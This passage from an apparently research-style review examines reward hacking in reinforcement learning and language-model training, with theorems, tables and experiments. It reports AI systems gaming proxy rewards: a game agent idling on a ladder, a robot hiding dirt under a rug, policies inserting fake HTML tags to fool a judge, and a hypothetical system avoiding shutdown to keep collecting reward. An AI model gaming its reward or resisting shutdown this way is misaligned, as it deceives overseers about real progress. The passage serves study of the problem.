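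| | True reward | Value | Proxy, 5% value | Proxy, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.27 | −0.04 | 0.93 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.63 | 19.98 | 19.96 |
| Average per step if the system keeps cycling | 0.37 | – | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Average per step if it stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | – | −0.04 | 0.93 |

With 5% value, cycling is still the best policy. With 10%, staying at the instrumental goal earns more than twice as much proxy reward as cycling, although the terminal goal still gives over 20 times as much reward per visit. The best policy changes at about 7.2%.

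Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the best policy under the proxy is the worst policy under the true reward if $M$ is large enough and the exit probability is small enough. The exit probability matters because it limits how often the system can collect the large reward. If it were 1/15 instead of 1/50, a cycle would take only 17 steps, and the switch would happen at about 12.6%.

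They expect similar trouble in other environments where the system cannot return often to the states with high reward, but can return often to some state that has high value and a reward well below average. This suggests why ease of learning and reward hacking can go together. A bonus at the instrumental goal helps an inexperienced learner because it can be collected early and often, and an experienced learner can exploit it for the same reason.

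The theorem covers only the three-state example, and it assumes that training finds the best policy under the proxy. An agent whose training stopped early might never learn that staying at the instrumental goal yields more proxy reward.

### How preference learning can cause the mixing

Value can end up in a reward function without anyone adding it deliberately. People often choose things for their consequences, as when someone eats vegetables for health rather than taste. Marklund and colleagues model a person who compares short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each clip and the value of the state where it ends. Standard reward learning assumes that the person compares only the rewards.

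Suppose each comparison shows two single moves from the same starting state. The starting state's reward cancels, so the person's choices depend only on the values of the two end states. The learner treats these choices as reflecting differences in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the share of value is 100%. In the three-state example with an exit probability of 1/50, the worst policy is optimal under this learned reward whenever the terminal goal's reward is more than about 1.02.

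Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned function becomes a blend of reward and value. The share of value in practice is unknown, since it depends on how people really choose and whether they understand what they are judging.

Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the trained system stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which people want a system to shut down, so they reward it for each step towards shutting down. The system could earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

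### Paying for value or for a change in value

Potential shaping can use the same information without changing the goal, because it rewards the change in value between one state and the next. In the undiscounted three-state example, with the table's values as potentials, entering the instrumental goal adds 18.27 to the reward, moving on to the terminal goal adds 1.37, and returning to the common state subtracts 19.63. Apart from rounding, these cancel over a cycle, so cycling still averages 0.365. Staying at the instrumental goal brings no change in value, so it still averages −1.

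As in the five-state corridor, the right action now also has the higher immediate reward. It earns 0.365 on average, while staying put earns 0 in the common state and −1 at the instrumental goal.

| | Bonus for staying at the instrumental goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the value at every step | 18.27 every step | Stay at the instrumental goal |
| Pay the change in value | 0 | Keep cycling |

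The step-by-step rewards for language models described earlier can also be based on either value, by adding up estimates of the chance of success, or the change in value, as in Setlur and colleagues' progress scores.

The best policy's advantage function is also a difference in value, and Marklund and colleagues cite a result by Knox and colleagues (2024) that using it as the reward preserves the optimal policies. In practice the designer has only an estimate of it, and Knox and colleagues found that training on learned estimates went poorly in several tasks. Potential shaping is less sensitive to such errors.

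### The true reward changes by a covariance

The three-state example involves repeated visits. A model that writes one answer and receives one score cannot loop this way, but it can still move towards answers that the proxy overrates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives how much the true reward changes if training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty.

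That policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight,

$$w(y)=\frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}\big]}$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and the average is over the starting model's answers. The weights average 1. If $r$ is the true reward, its average after training is $\mathbb{E}[w\,r]$, so the change is

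$$\mathbb{E}[w\,r]-\mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}(r,w)$$

The true reward therefore rises if good answers tend to receive large weights and falls if bad ones do. When the penalty is strong, the weights are close to $1+(\hat r-\mathbb{E}[\hat r])/\lambda$, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\;\rho\;\sigma_r\,\sigma_{\hat r}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ are their standard deviations. The proxy's standard deviation affects the size of the change, and the correlation determines its sign.

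This approximation fails when the penalty is weak, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest scores. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Plain answers have a true reward of 0, good answers 1, and answers containing an exploit −1. The proxy scores the plain and good answers correctly but scores answers containing an exploit at 3.

| KL penalty | Plain | Good | Exploit | Average true reward |
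|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.19 |
| $\lambda=2$ | 68% | 28% | 4% | 0.24 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 51% | 35% | 13% | 0.22 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 13% | 23% | 64% | −0.41 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.62 on the starting model's answers, so gentle training raises the true reward. Stronger training lowers it sharply. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising a correlated proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than a base policy. By that definition, only the last row shows reward hacking, although the true reward has already begun to fall at $\lambda=1$.

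A developer can estimate the covariance before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though weak penalties required more. But an exploit that the starting model uses once in a million answers would probably not appear in a sample of that size. To use the formula, the developer also needs the true reward or a trusted stand-in for it.

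The formula describes the policy that training reaches if it succeeds, not how long that takes. Actual training may stop well short of that policy. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the highest possible gain in the reward model's own score was 2.76. Best-of-N sampling reached 2.72, while the best GRPO run reached 2.12 and the best PPO run 2.08.

### What averaging several reward models can fix

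Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the covariance to explain why an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, can reduce reward hacking. They show that when rewards are bounded, the true reward lost by training on a proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's typical error on the starting model's answers. If the models' errors are independent and average zero for every answer, the error of the averaged score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ models, so using four models instead of one halves the bound.

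The constant grows very quickly as the KL penalty weakens. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a root-mean-square error, the proof gives a constant of about 7 at $\lambda=1$, 109 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 5 billion at $\lambda=0.1$. No policy can lose more than 2 with rewards in this range, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as $\lambda$ falls, though an ensemble may still help.

Averaging reward models also reduces the variance that comes from their errors while keeping the variance that comes from the true reward. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1, and each model adds an independent error with a variance of 1. A single model's scores then have a variance of 2, and the average of five models has a variance of 1.2. The covariance with the true reward is 1 in both cases. Under a strong KL penalty, optimising against the single model therefore produces a larger gain in proxy reward than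 optimising against the average, but about the same gain in true reward.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theorem assumes away errors that the models share, which limited the ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Why a well-fitted reward can still choose badly

A learned proxy can have a low training error and still be unsafe to optimise. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this for rewards that are linear functions of known features, fitted to Bradley-Terry comparisons in the standard way. The error in the fitted reward shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows, when each kind of error is weighted by how often the data would reveal it. Yet in a problem the paper constructs with four possible actions, the action with the highest fitted score has an expected regret of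 at least 0.1, however large the dataset.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose people compare answers A and B thousands of times, but compare answer C with A only once. C is one point worse than A, so it wins that comparison 27% of the time. If C wins, the fit gives it a much higher score than A, because no other data contradict that result. A policy that always picks the top score then chooses C. The policy's expected regret is at least 0.27, and further comparisons of A and B do not reduce it. The single misleading comparison hardly affects the average training loss.

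Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which lowers an option's score more when the data leave that score more uncertain. In the same four-action problem, a pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. They see the KL penalty as a rough version of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover.

Some errors remain even when every answer appears in many comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which people never compare answers that use a search tool with answers from memory, only answers of the same kind. Adding 10 points to every answer in one group and subtracting 10 from every answer in the other doesn't change the training loss. Reinforcement learning on those scores would push the policy strongly towards the first group, even if that group's answers were worse. The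 20-point shift between the groups would also greatly increase the reward variance on prompts where the policy gives both kinds of answer, which would make this mistaken reward unusually easy to climb.

### When the KL penalty does not protect

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but even a small move can be enough to game the reward if some reward errors are extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

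If a policy raises the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1% and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 points. It can get a similar gain by raising the chance of an error above 1,000,000 to 0.001%. The table gives the KL divergence each change requires when the starting chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-x}$ (not heavy-tailed).

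| Error above | Chance after the change | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in proxy reward with less and less KL by using rarer and larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting model. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, it can barely change over such a small distance, so the policy gets a very high proxy reward while being about as useful as the starting model.

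By contrast, if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption that real reward models seem to violate. In the small example above, the exploit did damage even though scores had an upper limit, because the error fell on a bad answer.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. In one test, scores for 16,000 answers written by Llama were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences that the larger model overrated also found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 units and the average score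 by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and later reward models may behave differently.

Bounding the reward removes this failure but can distort the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading system, whose true profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward has a ceiling and a floor, the system has no incentive to make very large gains larger or very large losses smaller.

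### Speed and direction

These results support two claims. The first is that a reward with widely spread scores changes the policy faster, whatever behaviour it favours. The second is that some changes that make a reward easier to learn from also change which behaviour it favours.

| Result | Claim it supports | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues' bound on training time | Speed: low reward variance delays any change in the true reward, good or bad | Policy gradient with small steps and no rescaling for each prompt |
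| Covariance formula | Both: the proxy's spread sets the size of the first change, and its correlation with the true reward sets the sign | Training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty |
| Unhackability theorem | Direction: any useful proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward reverses some pair of policies | Every stochastic policy counts, however unlikely |
| Mixing of reward and value | Direction: a small payment for a useful state can make the worst policy optimal | The large reward is hard to collect often, and training finds the proxy's best policy |
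| Heavy-tailed errors | Direction: extreme errors can raise the proxy reward without any real improvement | Errors have no practical upper limit, and training finds them |

Slow progress alone does not show that a reward gives worse answers higher scores, because the stalls that Shang and colleagues describe can occur even when the best answer has the highest score.

Multiplying all of a proxy's scores by the same number makes it steeper but does not increase the damage at a given KL distance from the starting model. It only changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, so both versions have the same best policy and the same true reward at that distance. Training on the steeper version may reach harmful policies in fewer steps, but a developer who stops at a fixed KL distance would avoid them equally well with either version.

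Changing the scores of some answers relative to others can change the average true reward a policy reaches at a fixed KL distance from the starting model. In the example with the exploit, the policy at $\lambda=1$ has a KL distance of 0.32 and an average true reward of 0.22. If the proxy had scored the exploit correctly, the best policy at that distance would have had an average true reward of 0.56.

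## Experiments on whether easier optimisation brings more reward hacking

The ideal experiment would change only the form of a reward and measure how much hacking follows. Most published experiments change something else, such as training length, model size or task difficulty. They show how hacking develops, but provide only indirect evidence about the effect of representation.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

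In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained systems to play nine video games without access to the score. One network learned a reward from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and another learned to play. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons instead of a person.

The player and the reward model normally learned together, so new comparisons could correct any error the player had begun to exploit. The team then took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new players from scratch. These players never did significantly better than players whose reward model kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found ways to raise the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. One example is the player described earlier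 that stayed at the top of a ladder.

Freezing affects whether the reward keeps up with the policy but leaves the reward's form unchanged. In a more relevant comparison from the same study, people replaced the program. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they favoured clips in which the player seemed to explore in a promising direction. Their judgements led to better results than the program's in Beamrider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues attribute much of the harm to this informal shaping, which created "reward pits" where the player repeated useless behaviour. But the people also made labelling errors and penalised deaths that the game score ignores, so the accuracy of the reward changed along with its form.

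### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can optimise a proxy before the true reward falls. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

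If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two methods. The first coefficient describes the early improvement and the second describes how quickly errors in the proxy catch up with it. Under the second formula, the true reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so the advantage of larger proxies came from a smaller $\beta$.

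These experiments varied the size of the proxy and the amount of data, both of which affect accuracy. They also included a weak test of whether anything besides accuracy matters. The team suspected that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of data, and found some support for this. But all the proxies had the same basic design, so the result may not extend to other forms of reward.

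The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. This is partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

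The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The correction changes the form of the objective, but also which answers it favours.

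A 2026 study worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a search for the best of many answers whose true rewards come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain is at most

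$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Each comparison covers two answers, so the data can identify the best of at most $2M$, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. If every answer is relevant and KL is not the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by only 37%.

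Aouad and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion as proxies. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data give little reason to prefer one over the other. A curve in $M$ explained 57%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, so they did not test what happens when reinforcement learning leads a policy to write new ones. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues varied data and model size but not the spread or granularity of the scores.

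### Sudden changes as agents grow stronger

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept each flawed reward fixed and made the agent more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those the fall was abrupt.

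One proxy reward used average speed in place of average commuting time. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway smoothly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the slip road, so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped car never arrived. In other tests, longer training, finer control of the cars and better information about infections also tended to lower the true reward.

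The nine proxies fall into three types, which gives a rough comparison of reward forms:

| Change from the true reward | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantities, different weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities for the same goal | 4 | 3 |
| Same quantity, measured in only part of the environment | 1 | 1 |

This pattern suggests that giving a term in the reward the wrong weight is less dangerous than rewarding the wrong quantity. The evidence is weak because the cases were few and hand-picked, and Pan and colleagues did not measure how easy each proxy was to optimise.

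Gao and colleagues found no such effect of policy size. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true reward at almost the same KL divergence and had a similar gap between proxy and true reward. This may be because even a small language model can easily exploit a reward model by writing longer or more flattering answers, while the smaller networks were not capable of the traffic exploit.

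### Steering training to a flat maximum

A different experiment changes the training update instead of the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change to the answer would lose most of the reward. An example would be a wrong answer that a judge accepts only because of some odd formatting. Their method steers the policy towards a flat maximum, a high point around which the reward falls slowly. The argument has three steps:

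1. Penalising the length of the gradient during training favours flat maxima. This is a familiar result from supervised learning.
2. At a flat maximum, small changes to the policy's answers barely lower the average proxy reward. If the proxy is also smooth, the policy will rarely produce two similar answers with very different scores.
3. If the true reward is smooth, similar answers deserve similar scores. A pair of similar answers with very different proxy scores must therefore involve an error, so a policy that avoids such pairs avoids those errors.

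The third step comes with a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other differ by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the chance that two sampled answers are that close and yet have proxy scores more than $K$ apart, where $K>L\delta$. The proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

$$2\big[\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big]^2P$$

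If $L\delta=0.5$, $K=3$ and one pair in ten is of this kind, the excess is at least 0.022. A policy with no such pairs avoids this source of error, but the proxy may still score that policy's answers incorrectly for other reasons.

The method maximises $J-c\,\|\nabla J\|^2$, where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, but sampling noise keeps the policy slightly off the top. At the same small distance from the top, a peak with 10 times the curvature has a slope 10 times as steep and a penalty 100 times as large.

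Computing the slope of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients. With the loss $\ell=-J$ and a small number $\varepsilon$,

$$\nabla\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|^2\approx\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big[\nabla\ell\big(\theta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)\big)-\nabla\ell(\theta)\Big]$$

The software computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again from the same answers and takes the difference. In one set of experiments, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

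### Results for learned and checkable rewards

Before testing the penalty directly, the team looked for the predicted link between gradients and accuracy. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the true reward. At regular intervals, they reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient first grew and the reward climbed quickly. As the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the maximum became flatter, and the proxy's loss on the policy's own answers fell. The resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty did not have the same effect.

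The next table compares the gradient penalty with a KL penalty and no penalty, using Qwen2.5 models. The chat rows give win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, which also supplied the preferences for the reward model. The mathematics rows give the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
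| Chat, learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

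The largest gains came with the judge, a small language model. Without a penalty, the policy learned to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which sharply raised the judge's scores while true accuracy fell, and the gradient grew as this hacking began.

The fixed rule rewarded both a correct answer and the right format. Without a penalty, the smaller model mainly optimised the format, which was easier. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. This is some of the most direct evidence that an easy component of a reward can divert optimisation from a harder one.

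On a harder set of mathematics problems, overall accuracy was 57.6% with the gradient penalty and 54.8% without. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy without the penalty rose slightly on the easiest problems but fell on all the others. Ackermann and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though overfitting to the training problems could produce the same pattern.

The theory relies on assumptions that language models do not clearly meet. It treats an answer as a point in continuous space with normally distributed noise around it, and it requires a measure of distance under which both rewards are smooth. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward is smooth only if the distance reflects meaning instead of wording. A proxy could also have a broad, flat region of overrated answers, such as overly long ones. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that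 their penalty might then encourage hacking, although they did not observe this.

### Why a flat maximum can help when a flat objective hurts

Low reward variance slows training because it makes the objective flat while the reward is still far from its maximum. The objective can also be flat at its maximum, where training can finish, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the length of the gradient. In the earlier example with answers A and B, which score 0 and 1, the gradient for B's logit is 0.0196 both when the policy gives B 2% of the time and when it gives B 98% of the time.

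A policy therefore benefits from a steep slope early in training and a flat surface at the end. In the summarisation runs, gradients were large while the reward was climbing and small afterwards. A penalty that is too strong can keep the reward from climbing. With exact gradients and $c=5$, the policy in the two-answer example would stop when B's probability reached about 6%, because beyond that point the penalty would grow faster than the reward.

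The results also do not show that a steep reward causes hacking. Every policy in a given comparison was trained on the same proxy reward, so the experiments compare possible outcomes of training rather than different forms of reward.

### A gridworld with a known gap

Potential shaping makes a reward easier to learn without changing which policies it favours, so it should help a system learn a flawed reward as readily as a sound one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combined shaping with a deliberately flawed reward. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one patch at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward uses a sensor that counts squares with no visible dirt, while the true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

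Random exploration rarely found either way of removing dirt from view, covering it or delivering it to the bin, so Osei added a shaping potential equal to minus the distance to the robot's current target. The target was the nearest dirt or, if the robot was carrying some, the bin. Although this shaping rewarded movement towards delivery, the robot's final policy after 500 episodes covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Covering a patch gives the same sensor reward as delivering it, but takes one action instead of many.

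The environment is simple enough for an exact account of the gap. Let the cost be the number of patches that the robot covers, plus one if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over any episode,

$$\text{total proxy gain}=\text{deliveries}+\text{cost}$$

because every patch that disappears from view is either in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands. As a remedy, Osei subtracted twice the cost from the training reward. Covering a patch then earned $1-2=-1$, apart from the shaping. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The identity also implies that a strict limit on the cost would guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given proxy gain, but Osei did not test such a limit.

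The experiment cannot show whether shaping made hacking more likely, because both robots received it. It cannot isolate the effect of the penalty either, because the second robot also trained for 300 more episodes and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. Both results come from a single layout. The remedy also requires a designer who already knows every exploit and can detect it.

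### When the exploit is the easier climb

Making a reward easier to optimise could also reduce hacking, if it mainly helps the policy find honest solutions. Suppose a correct solution and an exploit both score 1, and everything else scores 0. The logit of each then rises in proportion to its probability. If the policy solves the problem 20% of the time and uses the exploit 1% of the time, the correct solution's logit rises 20 times as fast as the exploit's. On a harder problem that the policy solves only 0.1% of the time and still exploits 1% of the time, the exploit's logit rises ten times as fast as the correct solution's.

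Several experiments are consistent with the idea that reward hacking depends on how hard the intended task is relative to the loophole. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that training on easier coding problems reduced hacking and delayed its start, while a side experiment with denser rewards gave no clear result. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that a policy took longer to exploit a loophole when the loophole was harder to find.

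The order of the problems may matter too. *SimHack* (2026) found that training on coding problems from easy to hard led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The paper suggests that correct answers became rare late in training and so competed only weakly with the exploit. Sampling more answers per prompt could also bring hacking forward. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 8 answers contains it 0.8% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 6.2% of the time. Larger groups are a standard remedy for rare rewards, so here easier optimisation did bring earlier hacking, though the reward stayed the same.

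Models that have finished training also tend to hack more when tasks are harder. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models two versions of each task, with the same exploits available but more honest work required in the harder version. No model exploited the harder version less, and the increase across all the models was statistically significant, though it was small for some (Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three puzzles harder in five stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and found that hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most of its five models. These tests measure when trained models use exploits, which may differ from how models learn to use them during training.

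Harder tasks do not always lead to more hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models hacked less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set, and attributes this to the hack also being harder to carry out on LeetCode. This supports the idea that the difficulty of hacking relative to solving the task matters, but that idea can be made to fit opposite results unless researchers measure both difficulties in advance.

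### Three rival explanations

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer opportunities. The model that concentrated on its format reward fits this account, as does the earlier DoorKey policy that walked in circles for a small step bonus. But the number of terms cannot be the whole explanation, because potential shaping adds a term at every step without making any new behaviour optimal, and the cleaning robot exploited the original sensor, not the added shaping.

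Other researchers attribute reward hacking to lost information. According to the Proxy Compression Hypothesis in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a proxy compresses many human concerns into a simple score, so very different behaviours receive the same reward, and optimisation then finds the easiest of them. The cleaning sensor is an example, since it gives the same reading for a clean square and a covered one. Pan and colleagues' results also fit the hypothesis, because replacing a quantity in the reward usually did more harm than changing its weight.

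The two accounts lead to different predictions about sparse rewards. A pass-or-fail score has few terms to exploit, but it also discards nearly all information about how the policy reached its answer. Under the compression account, well-chosen extra detail should therefore reduce hacking, while Yang and colleagues expect each addition to bring some risk. Neither account includes a way to measure the quantity it relies on, so existing results can't settle the disagreement.

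Relative difficulty is the explanation with the most direct support, because some of the experiments kept the exploits the same and changed only the honest task. It explains which behaviour a policy finds first better than it explains where training ends. If the exploit earns more reward than any honest solution, a policy that starts with an honest solution may still switch to the exploit later. The explanations are compatible, since lost information and badly chosen reward terms can both create exploits, and relative difficulty can determine how soon the policy finds them.

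### The missing experiment

A decisive test would keep the accuracy of the proxy fixed and vary the spread or granularity of its scores. Razin and colleagues came close with their compressed reward model, but that model ranked all answers to a prompt correctly, so there were no overrated answers to exploit. Their other proxies made errors but differed in accuracy as well as spread.

The test could start with one imperfect proxy and a stronger reward model used as the true reward. To vary the spread of the proxy's scores, researchers would apply several increasing functions to them. One version might widen the gaps between mediocre answers, and another the gaps between excellent answers. All versions would rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, so their accuracy would stay equal even as the policies moved towards different answers. Multiplying every score by the same number would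 not be enough, because it leaves the best policy at each KL distance unchanged.

Granularity is harder to isolate because rounding scores into a few levels creates ties, which changes accuracy. Researchers would have to count ties as half correct, add errors to the finer version until both were equally accurate, and check that they stayed equally accurate on the policies' own answers throughout training.

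They would then compare true reward between checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model, and separately between checkpoints with the same gain in proxy reward. For the second comparison, the original proxy would have to score all the answers, since gains on differently transformed scales are not comparable. They would use the same optimisation method for all runs, because of Gao and colleagues' warning about KL, but tune the step size separately for each version. The method should not divide by each group's standard deviation, at least at first, because that would remove much of the difference in spread. The runs would also need to continue well past the peak in true reward, with several random seeds, since Pan and colleagues found that hacking can appear abruptly.

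Repeating the test on easy and hard problems, with an exploit that a program can count, would help separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Expected result at equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| A steeper reward only speeds up training | The same true reward at equal KL and at equal proxy gain, in fewer steps |
| Added terms create new targets | Lower true reward when finer scores come from extra terms, but not when the same terms are merely spaced further apart |
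| Compression loses information | Higher true reward when finer scores distinguish honest work from the exploit |
| Relative difficulty decides | Less hacking when the change makes honest solutions easier to learn, and more when it does the same for the exploit |
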